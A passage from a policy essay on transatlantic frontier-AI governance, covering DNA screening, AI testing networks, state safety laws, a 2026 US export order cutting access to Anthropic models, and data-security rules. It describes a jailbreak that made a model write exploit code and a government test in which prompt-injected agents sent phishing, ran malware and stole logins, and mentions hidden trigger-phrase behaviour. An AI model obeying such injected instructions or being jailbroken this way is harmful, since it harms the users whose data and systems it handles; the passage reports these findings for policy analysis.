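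American policy works mostly through requirements on buyers. Under the Biden administration's 2024 framework, researchers with federal money would have to buy from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. His AI Action Plan that July kept the same basic approach and expanded it. Under the plan, every institution with federal research funding should use suppliers that both screen orders and verify customers, with enforcement instead of reliance on suppliers' own assurances. The plan also called for the White House science and technology office to work with suppliers on a way to share information about suspicious customers.

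The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would require companies that sell certain risky biotechnology products in the EU, including synthetic DNA, to screen orders and check that customers have a legitimate need.

A private start-up in Texas with no federal funding can choose a supplier that doesn't screen, because the American funding condition doesn't apply to it. Under the European proposal, any supplier that could legally sell to a similar start-up in Portugal would have to screen. But the proposal is not yet law, and the American framework stalled while officials were rewriting it. Neither government has a complete binding system, even though the two want almost the same thing and no large industry stands in the way.

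The delay is discouraging, but it seems to come more from slow institutions than from transatlantic disagreement. A deal on DNA screening would be fairly easy to design. Both sides could write the same international screening standard into their rules (the International Organization for Standardization published one in 2024), and their suppliers could warn each other about customers they had refused. Screening lists and software also need regular updates, because AI tools for designing proteins can make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. Microsoft researchers showed this in 2025 and worked with suppliers on a fix. Failure to agree on a common rule for DNA would make one for frontier models seem unlikely.

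### What the testing network has done

The United States launched the international network of AI testing institutes in November 2024, with the EU as a member. The network has run several joint exercises. In the first exercise, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same Meta model on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The second compared how well tests worked in different languages. The third, in mid-2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

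The participants mostly studied testing methods. Two institutes can give the same model the same task and get different scores because one allowed more attempts or gave the agent better tools. Until they settle such details, neither can rely on the other's results, and an agreement to recognise each other's tests would have little value.

The exercises are weak evidence of a shared front against misuse. Only the third dealt with cyberattacks, and none dealt with biological weapons. The published list of participants in the third includes the European Commission, France, Britain, Japan and five others, but not the United States, which founded the network. CAISI has worked closely with the British institute on actual frontier models. Similar work between CAISI and the AI Office would be much better evidence than another exercise on methods.

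Cooperation between CAISI and the AI Office has been difficult for practical reasons. The most sensitive test results, such as exactly how a model could help someone make a weapon, are dangerous in themselves, and CAISI can draw on classified knowledge that American agencies don't share widely. The AI Office is also a regulator that can fine the companies whose models it tests, so developers may be franker with CAISI, which can't fine them.

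### Did governments agree, or did companies reuse one policy?

The sceptics' best evidence is the order of events. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety policies in 2023, and 16 companies promised to write such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The EU's code and the American state laws came afterwards. California's legislators found in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice, and that the remaining problem was inconsistent reporting. The law also allows companies to publish the required information in the documents they already release with each model.

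On this view, the rules match because the same few companies already followed the same few practices, not because American and European officials agreed on them. If so, the overlap depends on company policies, which can change. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless its safeguards were ready. California's law allows such a change if the company publishes the new policy and a justification within 30 days.

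Companies also try to shape the laws. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would have applied only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, much the same figures as in SB 53. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considered the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

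The objection is mostly right about where the overlap came from, but less convincing about what the laws add. Before 2025 a developer could abandon its safety policy and face nothing worse than bad publicity. Now California can fine it for breaking its own policy or lying about it. The American Enterprise Institute is usually wary of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In Europe, the AI Act requires a developer to reduce systemic risks whatever its policy says, so it cannot lower the standard simply by rewriting that policy. The AI Office can also disagree with a developer about whether it has reduced those risks.

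Copying is also a normal way for rules to converge. New York's governor and legislature deliberately moved their law towards California's, and the result closely follows it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has since passed a frontier law as well. The states needed no treaty, but they share a country and a set of large employers, and each could copy the others without giving anything up. Europeans and Americans would have to decide whose tests count and who gets to see the results, and no company can make those decisions for them.

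California's law contains a small example of how that might work. The state can designate a federal rule on incident reporting as equivalent to its own or stricter. A developer that chooses to report under the federal rule then counts as complying with California's, and breaks California's law if it fails to meet the federal one. A transatlantic deal would need this narrow sort of recognition. It covers a single duty, and the state must withdraw it if the federal rule becomes too weak. It applies only to federal rules, so California would have to amend the law before a report to the AI Office could count.

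### Could either side undo the overlap?

Congress could override most of the American rules by passing a law. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

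As of December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and his co-authors call a remarkable shift. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Republican, also wanted to leave room for Utah and other states.

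Federal pre-emption of the state rules could help or hurt a transatlantic agreement, depending on what replaced them. The EU can't easily negotiate with three states, so a single national law of similar strength would help by giving it one partner and one set of rules to compare with its own. A law that cancelled the state rules and put little in their place would do harm, because testing would then depend on whether the White House was willing to ask for it, and the EU would again be comparing a statute with non-binding promises.

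EU simplification looks less dangerous so far. The Commission's November 2025 proposal, which became the July 2026 amendment, mainly sought to give companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Those rules have little to do with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Loosening them might even help a deal on misuse, since they are among the parts of the Act that American critics dislike most.

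The systemic-risk threshold is more vulnerable to revision, because the Commission can change it without reopening the whole Act. It could reasonably be raised, because training runs have grown and a small AI Office may do better to concentrate on the most capable models. A European threshold of 10²⁶ operations would match California's and please many developers. But a model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations would no longer have to undergo safety tests on either side of the Atlantic unless the Commission singled it out.

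## Who gets access to powerful models and warnings about them

The US and the EU could disagree over who may use AI models even if they tested them in the same way. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers. Developers can try to block harmful requests, but an attacker's request to find weak points in code looks much the same as a defender's. Fear of misuse therefore gives a government a reason to keep such a model from foreigners, and gives its allies a reason to want it quickly. Anthropic's Mythos model led to this argument between Washington and Brussels in 2026.

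### A head start for some defenders

Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It warned that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers couldn't first test it against their own defences, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Instead of a public release, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access for defensive work. A partner runs the model over its own code, checks which reported flaws are real and fixes them, ideally before attackers have a comparable tool.

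Anthropic began with 11 partners, all based in the United States. They included Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft, security firms such as CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. By early June the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and fixing them had become the slowest part of the work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

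The first group included no EU-based bodies, Semafor reported, although Britain's AI Security Institute could test the model. Europeans still benefited indirectly, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, users everywhere can install the update. But American partners had little reason to check software that European hospitals, utilities and banks had built for themselves.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the European Commission to offer access to OpenAI's own new model, IAPP reported.

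Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and offered ENISA a place in Glasswing, which would make ENISA the first EU body with access to Mythos. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. Its announcement did not name the countries or organisations, so it is hard to tell how many are European companies.

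ENISA could not use the model until the EU had set up a secure way of handling it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Anthropic and the EU were also discussing how much access the company would have to EU systems when European officials used Mythos, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

### The June order

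On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to trusted Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found and reported a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this report triggered what followed.

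On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

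The US order did not cover the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept using it. A tool that had already found thousands of flaws stayed in use, while the public lost a model with much stronger safeguards. Constantin also reported that the order cut ENISA off, but the agency had no working access at the time, and the order interrupted its negotiations.

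On Sunday 14 June the Commission said that it was assessing the effect of the US access cut on European users, and that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen was sharper the next day, saying that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk," according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She called for cooperation on powerful models but also said the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty. The president of Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, complained that Europe's access to the best models depended on American goodwill, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026).

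At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, von der Leyen argued for partnership. President Macron looked for a practical way around the ban and led talks on supplying advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The Commission expected to meet Anthropic again in San Francisco the next day, with ENISA officials present. On 25 June Virkkunen said the EU had recently held talks in Washington about the restrictions. Those talks did not win ENISA early access. When the US first eased the order on 26 June, it restored Mythos 5 only to organisations on an American list and to Anthropic's foreign staff.

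### What the order rested on

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

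Neither of these is likely to cover the use of an AI model. An engineer in Munich who sends a question to a model running in Virginia receives an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as falling outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked the power to control it.

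Commerce's best argument is probably that remote use can leak technology through distillation, even if nobody steals the weights. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department's own rules do not count merely potential access to a technology as releasing it. The essay also calls it odd to use a regulation about Russian and Chinese military intelligence to restrict every foreign national. Under that restriction even a Dutch hospital needed a licence, which the risk from Chinese spies doesn't explain.

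An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The controls ended a week later, so the courts may not settle the question until Commerce uses this power again.

Lutnick's letter gave no detailed reason for the order. The White House had reportedly become worried about Chinese access to Mythos 5 after hearing from Amazon (RANE, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said CAISI, the department's testing centre, makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026).

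Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary export licence applications, but they did not have to approve this letter. Of the three, the State Department is the most likely to ask how a ban would affect allies, so its absence fits Leicht's reading that officials did not seriously consider allies.

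Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious, saying that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept Europeans from an ability they could already get from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share. The administration says the company failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

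### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing organisations on an attached list, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

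Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly outside the United States. Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over access for its other partners, even though the formal controls had ended. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing the model for defensive use only, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

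| Who | Access | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly American companies, banks and agencies | Mythos Preview | From April 2026 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview, for testing | April |
| About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Glasswing, once they met security requirements | Announced 2 June |
| NATO | Glasswing | After the programme expanded |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, for defence only | Offered in late May; testing by 10 September |
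| ENISA | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | About a week after its release on 3 September |
| ENISA and the British institute | No access to the newer Mythos 5.1 | As of September |

ENISA waited about five months after Mythos was first announced to get access, but the US order was in force for only 18 days of that period. Anthropic's choice of partners and the talks over secure access probably explain more of the delay, although the US government's continuing role after 30 June makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. The Commission has not said whether political pressure helped. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models became enforceable on 2 August, and EU officials had said they would seek access if necessary.

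Those legal powers would help less than they seem to. The AI Office can examine a model to check whether its developer follows the law, but that would not give a French power company the right to use the model on its own software. It is also less clear how far the Act applies to a model that a developer shares only with selected partners.

### The one-page partnership

On 25 June American media reported that Washington had proposed an AI partnership statement to the EU. The one-page draft had three strands: "innovation-friendly" regulation, cooperation on developing and exporting the AI stack, and joint action to encourage investment. *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*, a report by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that EU ambassadors had heard a briefing on the draft that week and that some governments feared it would mainly help the United States promote its own AI.

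None of the three strands dealt with the dispute of the previous two weeks. A European government that signed would have endorsed lighter regulation and American exports without a promise about access to models or notice before the next restriction.

The draft seems to have become part of a wider text. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has almost the same passage as the draft on trusted collaboration, fair competition and the "physical backbone" of AI, meaning minerals, energy, computing power and chip factories. It is written on behalf of "the undersigned" rather than the United States and one partner. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, nearly three dozen countries signed an AI declaration under Pax Silica. That declaration appears to be this joint statement.

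The shared wording suggests that Washington offered many governments the same statement rather than one written for Europe. It does not show that the EU accepted the statement. The EU did join Pax Silica itself on the day the draft became public, but only after months of internal debate, so that decision was not a response to the draft.

### Restrict the tool or share it?

The case for the June order is stronger than many of its critics allowed. Once a hostile state has used a model to find a flaw in a power grid, it keeps that knowledge even if the model is switched off. A government that hears of a possible bypass has to decide before it knows how bad the problem is, and a restriction of two or three weeks is easier to reverse than a large attack. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public since April for much the same reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access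 to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

One reason to share access and warnings early is that defenders have little time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Each month that European defenders wait leaves them less of that time to prepare. Anthropic estimates that a successful attack on most of the Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people. Many of them would live in other countries.

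Delays also matter because repairs can help attackers. When a company publishes an update, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it fixed, then search other programs for the same mistake. A defender with a model like Mythos could find and fix the mistake in those programs first, while a defender without one may learn of it only after a break-in.

Within a week of the order, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift it, the German Marshall Fund reported. Their objection is most convincing where the order cut off vetted defenders. The jailbreak mattered because it might let unvetted users get Mythos's abilities through a public product. Glasswing partners already had those abilities with the government's knowledge, so taking Mythos 5 from them did little about the jailbreak. A short suspension of Fable 5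 was defensible given what officials knew, but keeping allied cyber agencies out was much harder to justify.

Sharing models with allies carries a risk, because every new partner is another place where a spy could steal a password or a dishonest employee could misuse the model. A European cybersecurity agency is an attractive target. The Commission and ENISA are building a secure testing platform, but it was not due until the end of 2026. Washington could reasonably have asked for secure computers, named users and records of every request. An ally can meet those conditions, unlike a restriction based on nationality.

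### The cryptography warning

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

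Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. The United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

It is unclear what the US government or the companies told ENISA, the Commission or EU governments before the announcement, though a private briefing is quite possible. Britain has shared intercepted communications with the United States since the 1940s, while the EU has no intelligence service with a comparable relationship. American officials might be more inclined to call officials in Berlin or Paris than in Brussels, and the information could then take time to reach other member states.

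Europe's visible disadvantage so far is small. The public advice to switch to newer cryptography reached everyone within days, and a European bank can follow it as well as an American one. The detail that the companies withheld matters more. A large organisation may need years to replace its cryptography, and if it doesn't know which algorithm is weak, it may spend the first year on the wrong systems instead of starting with those that use that algorithm. Meanwhile, hostile states can record encrypted messages and read them later if they find the weakness themselves.

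The case for secrecy is stronger for a warning about a weak algorithm than it was for Mythos. A company can monitor how ENISA uses a model and withdraw access after abuse. If the algorithm's name leaks, mathematicians and AI models everywhere can start looking for the flaw, and the leak can't be undone. This is a good reason to tell only a few people, but that group could include Europeans.

Europeans also have a reason not to rely on the National Security Agency for such news. The agency protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so a weakness in European encryption may be useful to it. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies' joint statement announced no pause. If they agreed to limit the work to such a team, Europeans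 would probably not learn of future discoveries until the agency was ready to tell them.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Two companies had just found weaknesses separately, which supports her point.

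### What a standing rule would need

In Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked most of the questions that a standing rule would have to answer. They wanted to know what evidence justified the order, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when access returned. They did not ask about allies. A rule that worked for both sides of the Atlantic would need at least the following:

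1. A published trigger that applies to every developer. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It would score how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June jailbreak would have scored low on the first point.
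2. A list of allied defenders, cleared in advance, who keep their access when a government suspends a model for the public. They would have to accept security checks and use the model only for defence. The list should cover new versions as well, or an ally could end up with a tool that attackers have overtaken.
3. Prompt notice and reasons, in confidence if necessary. An agency that learns about a suspension from a company's website can't warn the hospitals that depend on the model.
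4. An end date. A suspension could lapse after, say, 14 days unless a named official renewed it on new evidence.
5. A separate channel for discoveries such as the cryptographic weaknesses, since access to a model doesn't bring access to what its developer has found. A few cleared experts in each country could receive the details, while everyone else got advice on what to replace first.

Under these terms, Commerce could still have suspended Fable 5 on 12 June. Cleared European agencies would have kept access to Mythos 5 and received an explanation within a day or so. The suspension would have lapsed by 26 June unless officials showed why it should continue.

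The US and the EU have both started on parts of this. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process in which developers can show a model to the government up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told Congress he expected more rules on frontier releases. In July the Commission promised to draw up a European blueprint for access to advanced models, one of nine measures in a plan that included no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. But a European blueprint can't bind the US Commerce Department, and the American process doesn't guarantee that allies will be included.

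The easiest first step would be for Washington to accept ENISA and the national cyber agencies as trusted partners under the June executive order, which would require no treaty or change to the AI Act. But that status would be of little use in a crisis if Commerce could revoke it at any time, so the Europeans would need at least a promise of notice and a chance to respond before losing it.

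## Whose access to data each side fears

In the dispute over Mythos, the US government worried about who would use the model, while the EU also had to consider who would see its data.

People use "data security" for at least three different concerns. European privacy law protects individuals' personal data from foreign governments, including friendly ones. American security law keeps large collections of sensitive data away from a short list of adversaries. AI developers want to stop rivals from stealing their models' weights or copying what the models can do. China is a concern in all three cases, so data looks like a promising area for cooperation. But the EU's highest court has ruled twice that Europeans' data has too little protection from American surveillance.

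### What Washington keeps from China

The main American rule began under President Biden and took effect under President Trump, so it has already survived one change of government. Under the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), in force since 8 April 2025, an American company that wants to make a deal involving personal data has to work through four questions:

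1. **Is the data sensitive?** The rule covers genetic and related biological data, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, precise location, health, finances, and combinations of identifiers such as a name linked to a device number.
2. **Is there enough of it?** The company counts the Americans whose data is involved over the previous 12 months. Removing names or encrypting the data doesn't take it outside the rule.
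3. **Who is on the other side?** The listed countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also reaches foreign companies that are at least half owned from those countries, and people who live there or work for such companies.
4. **What kind of deal is it?** Selling or licensing the data is banned. So is any deal that gives the other side access to bulk genetic data. Hiring a supplier or an employee, or taking an investment, is allowed if the company meets federal security requirements.

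| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

An American insurer with health records on 12,000 patients may hire a programmer in Shenzhen only if its security measures keep the programmer from reading identifiable records. If it had records on 9,000 patients, this restriction wouldn't apply. A genetic testing company may not have a Shanghai laboratory analyse 150 Americans' genomes, however good the laboratory's security is.

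Restrictions on government-related data apply at any volume. This category includes a single soldier's location history from a listed military site and any data that a seller markets as belonging to federal employees. A separate 2024 law bars data brokers from selling any amount of Americans' sensitive data to companies that China or three other adversaries control.

Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule*, a guide for the college's staff, compares the rule to an export control. The comparison is apt because the government treats a collection of sensitive data as a strategic asset, much like an advanced chip, and a patient's consent doesn't make a banned sale legal. The rule's weakness is that it covers deals but not theft. In 2015 hackers whom American officials linked to China stole the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office.

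The rule also affects Europeans. An American company that sells or licenses bulk data to a buyer in Germany must contractually forbid the buyer from reselling the data to the listed countries. The rule treats a German firm with a Chinese majority owner as Chinese.

### How Europe reaches the same companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects each individual's data, so it applies to one patient's record as much as to a million. It also covers transfers to any country outside the European Economic Area. Data can flow freely if the European Commission has decided that the receiving country protects data adequately, which the EU's courts interpret as protection "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. Otherwise the sender normally needs another safeguard, most often standard contractual clauses, terms the Commission has approved in advance. The sender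 must also check that the other country's law doesn't make those terms ineffective.

The EU has no adequacy decision for China, whose intelligence law obliges companies to assist the state. This was central to the case against TikTok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company in the EU, fined it €530 million in May 2025, including €485 million for illegal transfers to China. TikTok had told the regulator that it kept European users' data outside China and that staff in China only accessed it remotely. The regulator held that remote access was also a transfer, and that TikTok had not shown that the data was adequately protected from the Chinese authorities. During the inquiry, TikTok discovered that some of the data had been stored on Chinese servers. The regulator ordered it to fix or stop the transfers within six months. TikTok appealed, and an Irish court let the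 transfers continue in the meantime.

The European penalty left TikTok's ownership unchanged, while the United States dealt with the company by changing its owners. Congress passed a law in 2024 that required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the American business or lose access to the market. A joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the business in January 2026.

Regulators responded faster to DeepSeek, whose cheap chatbot became popular in early 2025. Italy's data protection authority asked what the company did with users' data, and DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Two days after asking, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under European law because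 it sent German users' data to China without adequate protection. The two American companies then had to decide whether to remove the app.

These orders apply only to DeepSeek's own service. They don't affect a company in Milan that downloads the model's weights and runs them on its own machines, because this sends no data to China.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that looks closer to the American approach. It would let the EU designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and restrict high-risk suppliers from that country in 18 critical sectors, including health and energy. Mobile operators would have three years to remove such suppliers' equipment from the most sensitive parts of their networks. The proposal doesn't name China, though Huawei is the obvious target. Not naming a country suits European law and helps avoid angering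 Beijing, but it also means a future Commission could in principle apply the same criteria to an American supplier.

The US and the EU have reached similar conclusions about the same Chinese companies. Officials in Washington and Dublin both fear that Beijing can make a company hand over any data it holds. An American ban on selling genomes to China and a European fine for sending user data there work well alongside each other, and neither side needed the other's permission to act. It is much less clear what a joint data rule would add.

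### Testing a rival's model

CAISI has produced the most detailed government evidence on Chinese models. Its September 2025 comparison covered much more than safeguards, testing DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 sets of tasks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all of them, with the widest gaps in programming and cybersecurity.

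AI agents carry out tasks such as reading email or using a browser. An attacker can hide an instruction in a document that an agent reads, for example "send the user's password to this address". For anyone who handles sensitive records, the U.S. evaluation's most useful finding is that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than agents based on American models to follow such instructions, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. This is a serious flaw even if DeepSeek and the Chinese government mean no harm, because other attackers could exploit it.

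Other measures are harder to separate from commercial rivalry. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones, a finding that depends on a judgement about what counts as misleading. It also found that one American model was on average 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but price is not part of a security assessment. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, lists performance, cost, security and adoption together as areas where DeepSeek lags, all of which may matter to a buyer.

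CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and again found it behind the leading American models.

A government's tests of a rival's product are credible when others can repeat them, and others can repeat CAISI's tests because DeepSeek publishes its weights. If Britain's AI Security Institute or the EU's AI Office ran the same hijacking test and got a similar ratio, the suspicion of bias would mostly disappear. But benchmarks cannot prove that a model has no hidden behaviour triggered only by a secret phrase. The tests also do not show what DeepSeek does with its app users' conversations, which concerned the Italian and Berlin regulators. CAISI and the European authorities have examined different parts of the problem, so they have a practical reason to exchange results.

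### When the foreign government is American

Europeans object that the Chinese government can compel companies to hand over foreigners' data, and that those foreigners have no real remedy. Europeans object to two American laws on the same grounds.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US providers. Under the process described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. A special court approves it for up to a year. Agencies then direct companies to hand over particular targets' communications, without needing a judge to approve each target. A target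 must be a foreigner whom officials reasonably believe to be abroad, and the purpose must be foreign intelligence, but the target need not be suspected of a crime.

The US government estimated that it had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Even if every target were European, they would be a small fraction of the EU's population, but the agencies also collect messages that other people send to targets. European security services have an interest in the programme too, because American agencies pass on warnings about terrorist plots.

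The CLOUD Act of 2018 mainly concerns criminal investigations. An American company served with a valid US warrant or other legal order must produce the requested data if it controls that data, wherever it is stored. Data on a server in Frankfurt can therefore still be subject to such an order if Microsoft or Amazon runs the server. The company can ask a court to cancel the order, but only on limited grounds, and the GDPR forbids it to hand over European data solely because a foreign court has ordered it to. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

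### Three deals and two judgments

The EU and the United States have tried three times to establish a stable legal basis for transatlantic data flows. The Commission accepted the first arrangement, Safe Harbour, in 2000. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, the Austrian law student Max Schrems complained that Facebook was sending his data to a country where it wasn't safe. The EU's Court of Justice agreed in 2015 and struck down Safe Harbour.

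Its replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 to 2020. In Schrems II, the court found that Section 702 let intelligence agencies collect more than was strictly necessary, and that the official who handled Europeans' complaints was not independent enough and could not bind those agencies. The court allowed companies to keep using standard contractual clauses, but only if they checked that the data would be safe in practice.

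Applying that condition, the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States under such clauses. This is more than twice TikTok's fine for sending data to China. The fines show that European privacy law makes no exception for allies. They don't show that the regulator considers America more dangerous than China, because both penalties depended on many things besides the destination.

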